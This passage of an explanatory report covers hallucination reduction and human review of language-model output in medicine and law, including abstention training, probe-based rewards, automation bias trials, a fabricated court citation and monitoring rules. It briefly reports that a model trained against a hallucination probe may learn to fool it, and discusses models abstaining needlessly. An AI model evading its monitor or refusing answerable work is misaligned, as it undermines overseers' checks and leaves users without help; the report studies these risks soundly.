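| Abstain-R1 | 68.1% | 55.1% | 57.2% | 20.4% |
| No penalty for needless abstention | 82.4% | 63.8% | 46.1% | 36.2% |
| No unanswerable training problems | 4.4% | 3.1% | 67.5% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 52.2% | 46.5% | 78.6% | 8.5% |

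The fourth row shows the hallucination tax again. When trained without unanswerable problems, the model became better at the answerable ones and almost stopped declining to answer. The third row shows that the penalty for needless abstention also matters, because without it the model declined more than a third of the problems it could have been expected to answer.

Abstain-R1 detected missing information more often than DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, although DeepSeek-R1 was much more accurate on answerable problems. A weakness for high-stakes work is that Abstain-R1's training reward scores a wrong answer higher than an abstention when the problem is answerable. The training is therefore better suited to a form-filling assistant that must notice when a patient's weight is missing than to one that must recall doses from memory.

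### Using hallucination probes as the reward

The rewards described so far need a known right answer, which is hard to supply for a long report. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) at Goodfire, an interpretability company, replaced the known answer with probes on the model's activations. Some probes flagged doubtful claims in long answers by Gemma-3-12B, and the model had to keep, withdraw or correct each one. Other probes scored the withdrawals and corrections, and reinforcement learning favoured the ones with high scores. Running the probes over the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800. The team estimated that having a large model check the claims by web search would have cost about $344,000.

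Hallucinations fell by 58%, but most of that reduction depends on monitoring the model while it runs. Inserting corrections as the model wrote made the rest of its answer more accurate, which accounted for 35 points, and the corrections themselves accounted for another 13. Only 10 points came from the trained model writing fewer false claims by itself, so an operator who used the trained weights without the monitoring would get little of the benefit. The same monitoring reduced hallucinations by roughly 31% in the original model, without the training. The probes missed 44% of the hallucinations.

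The trained model made as many claims per answer as before, so its improvement did not come from leaving claims out. It also scored about the same on standard tests. A known risk is that a model rewarded through a probe may learn to fool it, so Prasad and colleagues ran the probes on a frozen copy of the original model. They saw no sign of evasion but accept that longer training might produce it. A single large model supplied the labels for the probes and graded the final results, so any systematic mistakes it made would be hard to detect, although the team also audited samples by hand.

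### When an operator should fine-tune

Prompting is worth trying first because it is much cheaper than training. Zong and colleagues found with I-CALM that stating the rewards in the prompt can improve abstention without training. Liang and colleagues found that putting five worked examples in the prompt, one of them unanswerable, raised the rate at which the original 3-billion-parameter model declined unanswerable problems from 9.4% to 59.2%. With the same kind of prompt, a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family declined 66.2% of unanswerable problems and identified what was missing in 60.1%, while answering 70.8% of answerable problems correctly. An operator who can run the larger model has little reason to train the smaller one.

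Fine-tuning makes more sense for an operator who has to use a small model, for instance because patient records can't leave the building, and who handles many similar requests. The reinforcement-learning results all come from models of 1.5 to 12 billion parameters, so they are a fair guide for that operator but provide little evidence of how the same training would affect a large commercial model.

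The data should come from the operator's own requests, with answers that someone has checked. For reinforcement learning, Jha and colleagues used about 8,000 questions, Damani and colleagues 20,000 and Shi and colleagues about 40,000. Between 10% and 30% of the examples should lack something essential, and a person should confirm that the gap really prevents an answer. It also helps to include the complete version of each of these requests, because otherwise the model may learn to decline a whole type of request, such as anything that looks like a referral letter. Computing is a smaller obstacle. Shi and colleagues needed about 150 hours of processor time on A100s, a common data-centre chip, to train each of their 7- and 8-billion-parameter models.

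Afterwards the operator has a different model, and the old measurements no longer apply to it. At least these tests need rerunning, on cases that played no part in the training:

- **Complete requests**, counting needless abstentions as well as errors.
- **Incomplete requests**, including kinds of gap that the training data did not contain.
- **Facts the original model had right**, to find out what the training overwrote.
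- **Other work the model does**, such as calculations, even if the training had nothing to do with it.
- **Tool calls**, because reinforcement learning has made some small models invent tools more often.

The operator must also refit any confidence cut-off and retest any probes, because the training has changed the scores and activations they rely on.

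## Human review and monitoring in service

A person usually reads and signs off an answer that has passed every automatic check. This step protects people only if the reader would notice an error. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other information contradicts it. Researchers first described it in aviation, and *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the evidence that it also affects doctors.

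### Why reviewers accept wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the most direct evidence on language models, a randomised trial run in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in.

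| | Sound advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| Correct first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the errors had no effect on those cases, the loss on the faulty cases was about twice the average. About 70% of participants chose to consult the model, according to NEJM Clinician. Training and the freedom to ignore the advice were not enough to prevent the loss. The trial had no group without AI and no group without the course, so it doesn't show whether the physicians would have done better alone or whether the course helped.

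Experience gives some protection against wrong advice from an AI. In a study by Dratsch and colleagues that Sánchez reviews, 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among the most experienced readers and from 79.7% to 19.8% among the least experienced. The suggestions were wrong in 12 of 40 cases, far more often than a system in clinical use would be. In another experiment, the same wrong advice did about as much harm when physicians thought it came from a human expert, so part of the problem is how people respond to advice from any source.

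Reviewers can also take the absence of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong. Ten breast-screening readers looked at scans with and without an AI that marks suspicious areas. On the cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many AI errors, but a document reviewer could make the same mistake by assuming that an unmarked paragraph has been checked.

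Some evidence suggests that clinicians do not always rely heavily on AI. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial in real clinics, where a classifier could barely distinguish notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who did not. The researchers take this as evidence against direct copying. But they did not plant errors, and the notes would also look alike if the chatbot and the physicians mostly agreed. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* cites a study of 223 dermatologists who relied little on AI advice, but its own participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. These participants reported less trust in the incorrect recommendations and still often accepted them, so a survey of trust is a poor substitute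 for measuring what reviewers do.

### How an invented case passes a lawyer's review

False citations in court are unusually well documented in public, because opposing lawyers have a reason to check each other's sources and judges publish what they find. One of the clearest examples involves the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), the main public prosecutor in England and Wales.

On 21 April 2026, a senior Crown prosecutor decided to continue the prosecution of a child and wrote a record of the reasons, which cited *R v J*, supposedly a 2024 Court of Appeal decision, three times. The Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision six days later. In October the Crown Prosecution Service sent the record to the child's lawyers, who discovered that *R v J* did not exist. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Cited Nonexistent Case in Child Prosecution* (2026) takes this timeline from the High Court's judgment,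 *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions* (EWHC 2778 (Admin), 2026).

The prosecutor said she had meant to cite a 2009 House of Lords decision, *R v JTB*. The judges called the explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the error did not affect the outcome (Rose, 2026, *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*). The judgment does not mention AI. The Guardian reported that it understood the citation came from an AI summary in an internet search, while the CPS said only that the error arose from legal research on the internet.

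The CPS also says its AI policy requires human checks for accuracy, yet the false case got past two prosecutors. One likely reason is that the law attributed to *R v J* looked right. The child's barrister accepted that several principles were uncontroversial, and the judges rejected her criticisms of the others. A reviewer who knew the law could agree with the whole record and see no reason to look up the case. Expertise helps a reviewer find bad reasoning, but finding an invented source requires looking it up, which a trainee could do in a few minutes. Neither account describes what the Chief Crown Prosecutor checked. A second review adds little if the second reviewer assumes the first one opened the sources.

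Earlier in 2026, the CPS's written submissions to the High Court included two fake cases, according to LawFuel's *Prosecution Lawyers to Apologise for Robot-Written Legal Submissions* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from England and Wales and found at least 25 cases from 2026 that involved false citations, undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. In one of them, a £16 million dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister relied on a ruling that an AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge.

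A UK list kept by the barrister Matthew Lee goes back further and reached 100 entries in October 2026. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, provisionally attributes 64 to people or companies without separate legal representation and 18 to lawyers or law firms. The other 18 are mixed or unclear. Most of the entries therefore involve people or companies who had no professional reviewer.

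Neither count gives an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI. Lee's list includes suspected and disputed cases, and its entries do not necessarily correspond to separate judgments. Both counts miss fabrications that nobody noticed, and many lower courts never publish their decisions. A rise in either count could mean more errors or better detection.

### What a reviewer needs

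The CPS record suggests that someone must open the source of every claim that could change a decision if it were wrong. In a court filing, the source is the cited page of the judgment; in a discharge summary, it is the entry in the record for each drug, dose and allergy. Software can show the passage next to the claim, provided it takes the passage from the source and not from the model's account of it. An explanation written by the model is no substitute because, as Sánchez warns, a persuasive explanation can increase trust without helping the reader tell correct claims from incorrect ones.

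The screen should also distinguish model-written text from human-written text, and list the automatic checks that failed or never ran. A newer randomised trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, supports showing warnings. In it, 72 AI-trained physicians evaluated six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and the advice contained serious errors in three cases. One group also saw the model's benchmark accuracy, along with a numerical rating and traffic light for each case, based on the average of three models from different families. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9).

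The trial tested the benchmark figure and the traffic light together, so it is unclear which one helped. A green light could also do harm if all three models make the same error. The display should distinguish "passed" from "not checked", and a reviewer should still open the source of a consequential claim even when it has passed.

When a decision, such as a diagnosis, has no source to check it against, the reviewer can write down a view before reading the model's. Sánchez recommends this order, though none of the reviewed trials tested it. Reviewers can also fail to use a model's correct answers. In a trial of 50 physicians by Goh and colleagues, GPT-4 alone scored 92% on written cases, but physicians with access to it scored 76%, about the same as those without it. A team should therefore count the correct answers its reviewers reject as well as the wrong ones they accept.

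A reviewer with a target of 30 documents an hour has two minutes for each, which is not enough to open ten sources. The workload has to be based on how long checking takes. The reviewer also needs the authority to reject a draft without a manager's consent, and rejecting should take no more effort than approving. Requiring a form to reject but only one click to approve encourages approval. These points rest on common sense, since none of the trials varied workload or authority.

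### Whether checking cancels the time saved

If reviewers must open every important source, a model may save little or no time. The few measurements suggest that it still saves time on long documents but may save none on short ones.

*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026) timed a German expert witness who writes damage reports on medical devices. With a model and automatic checks, writing time halved and research time fell by a third, but final review took twice as long. Total time fell by 30%. This figure is rough because it comes from one expert, who wrote three reports with the tools and three without.

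OpenAI's estimate for longer tasks is lower. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) collected work tasks that take professionals seven hours on average. According to *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), when an expert reviews GPT-5's output and redoes what fails, the work goes 1.12 to 1.39 times as fast, which saves 11% to 28% of the time. Review time alone limits the speed-up to 3.6 times, so even a model that never failed would leave nearly two hours of checking on a seven-hour task. Newer models should get closer to that limit, but passing it requires faster review.

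AI drafts save clinicians little time on replies to patients. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* describes a New York study of more than 55,000 messages, in which clinicians who used AI drafts replied about 7% faster, saving about 20 seconds. But reading both the message and the draft took an estimated 135% longer than reading the message alone. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) reports that staff used only 19.4% of the drafts, and that the system also wrote drafts for the 80% of messages that received no reply. Dartmouth researchers who analysed 146,000 conversations warn that heavily editing a draft may take longer than writing a reply from scratch, though Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) lists measuring editing time as future work.

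A time saving is also misleading if it comes from checking less. Lijo divides the minutes saved per task by the increase in the share of tasks released with an error. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task but three more tasks per 100 are released with an error, it breaks even when an error takes $18/0.03 = 600$ minutes to deal with later. If errors take longer than that, the tool wastes time overall.

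Lijo also works out how long a reviewer should keep looking. Suppose a share $q$ of drafts contain an error, finding one takes $\kappa$ minutes on average, fixing it takes $R$ minutes, and missing it costs $c$ minutes. If steady searching finds errors at a constant rate, the chance that a draft contains an error that the reviewer hasn't found after $V$ minutes is $q\,e^{-V/\kappa}$. One more minute finds it with a probability of about $q\,e^{-V/\kappa}/\kappa$ and then saves $c-R$ minutes. Checking stops being worthwhile when that expected saving falls to one minute, which happens when

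$$q\,e^{-V/\kappa} = \frac{\kappa}{c-R} .$$

The left side is the share of drafts released with an error, and the right side does not contain $q$. A better model therefore shortens the checking but does not reduce that share, until the model is so good that checking is no longer worthwhile. Making errors easier to find does reduce the share. The table uses $q=10\%$, $c=600$ and $R=10$.

| Average time to find an error | Best checking time per draft | Drafts released with an error |
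|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 12.3 minutes | 0.85% |
| 2 minutes | 6.8 minutes | 0.34% |

If putting each source next to its claim makes errors that much quicker to find, the team saves time and releases fewer errors. Trusting the language model too much leads to more released errors. In the five-minute case, a reviewer who believes that only 1% of drafts contain errors will check for less than a minute, and 8.5% of drafts will go out with an error. These figures come from a simplified calculation, which allows at most one important error per draft and assumes that the reviewer weighs costs exactly.

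Lijo tested how too much trust affects review, using an AI reviewer instead of a person. When told that the drafts had a tenth of their true error rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief than when told the true rate. The share of briefs in which it passed a wrong figure rose from zero to 22.5%.

### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

Reviewers know how many errors they catch but not how many they miss. A team can estimate the number missed by planting errors in drafts and counting how many the reviewers find.

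PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* summarises a simulation in which Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages each, with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts were faulty. On average, the physicians missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one physician addressed all four. They sent 35–45% of the faulty drafts unedited, according to epocrates. Yet 90% of the physicians considered the drafts trustworthy.

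A team can run the same test on its own work:

1. Copy real drafts and insert errors of the kinds the model makes, such as a changed dose, a missing allergy or an invented reference.
2. Keep a list of the planted errors, and have the software block the altered copies from reaching a patient, a court or a live record.
3. Mix the copies into the normal queue at a low rate. Tell reviewers that some drafts contain planted errors, but not which ones.
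4. Count the planted errors that reviewers catch, and separately the real ones.

Suppose reviewers catch 35 of 50 planted errors. Their catch rate is about 70%, with a 95% interval of about 56% to 81%. If they caught 40 real errors in the same period, the total number of real errors was probably about $40/0.7 \approx 57$, so the number they missed is

$$40\times\frac{1-0.7}{0.7} \approx 17 .$$

The interval for the catch rate implies about 9 to 31 missed errors. At the catch rate in Biro and colleagues' simulation, 40 caught errors would imply about 80 missed ones.

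The estimate assumes that planted and real errors are equally hard to spot. If reviewers catch 70% of the planted errors and find 40 real ones, the estimate is that they missed about 17. But if they caught only half of the real errors, they missed 40. Errors invented for a test may be too obvious, so it is better to reuse errors the model made in earlier work. But a collection of known errors leaves out those nobody has noticed, which may be the hardest to find. Separate catch rates for each type of error also help, because reviewers may find nearly all the wrong doses and hardly any omissions.

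### Monitoring after launch

A system can perform badly for years without any individual user noticing. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, an older prediction program, not a language model, before anyone evaluated it independently. Sánchez describes a study of 38,455 hospital stays in which the model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and 88% of its alerts were false alarms. Clinicians saw one alert at a time, so they could not see the overall error rate.

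A monthly audit can estimate that rate. A qualified person checks a random sample of released documents against their sources without knowing who approved them. If the 17 missed errors in the example were in different documents out of 2,000, an audit of 200 documents would find about two on average and would have roughly a one in six chance of finding none. A small audit that finds no errors is therefore weak evidence that a system is safe. Planted errors give a catch rate sooner, but audits show over time whether real errors are harder to find than planted ones.

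Near-miss reports record errors caught in review before they did harm, including the type of error and the version of the system. Staff will report more near misses if a report takes seconds and nobody gets blamed. The total is hard to interpret alone, because it rises both when the model gets worse and when staff report more of what they catch. The share of drafts that reviewers reject is also ambiguous. If it falls from 8% to 2%, the model may have improved or the reviewers may have stopped reading closely. If reviewers still catch the same share of deliberately planted errors, the second explanation is less likely.

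Reviewers may also lose the skill that makes their review useful. After four Polish endoscopy centres introduced AI, experienced doctors working without it found growths called adenomas in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4%. The study compared only the three months before the introduction with the three months after, so something other than AI could explain the drop. A team can still guard against loss of skill with little effort by having reviewers do some cases unaided and tracking the results.

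Any change to the model, prompt, tools or input forms can change the error rate. After each change, the team should repeat its pre-deployment test on fresh cases and keep the old version in service until it has the results. If the provider forces the change, reviewers can check every output until then. The team should also record which version produced each document, so that if one turns out to be wrong, it can find the others from the same version.

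Before launch, the team should also write down when it will suspend the system, because staff who depend on a system have reasons to explain away a bad month. Suppose the team accepts errors in 1% of documents and audits 300 a month, so it expects three errors. It could suspend the system if a month's audit finds eight or more. If the true rate is still 1%, this would happen by chance in only about 1% of months. If the rate rises to 3%, the rule would trigger in about two months out of three, and the chance of it triggering at least once in two months would be about 90%.

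Some events should stop the system without waiting for an audit. These include a single error that reached someone and could have caused serious harm, a failure of the automatic checks, and a catch rate on planted errors below an agreed minimum. The shutdown rule should name a person who can switch the system off without asking permission, and enough staff must be able to do the work by hand. That person should also order a check of documents released since the last satisfactory audit, because the fault may have begun weeks earlier.

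The system should return to service only after the team has found the cause and the system has passed a new test. The team also needs evidence before it relaxes human review. In Lijo's example, checking stops being worthwhile once the error rate falls to 0.85%. To be 95% confident that the model had reached that rate, a team would need 352 fully checked drafts in a row without an error.
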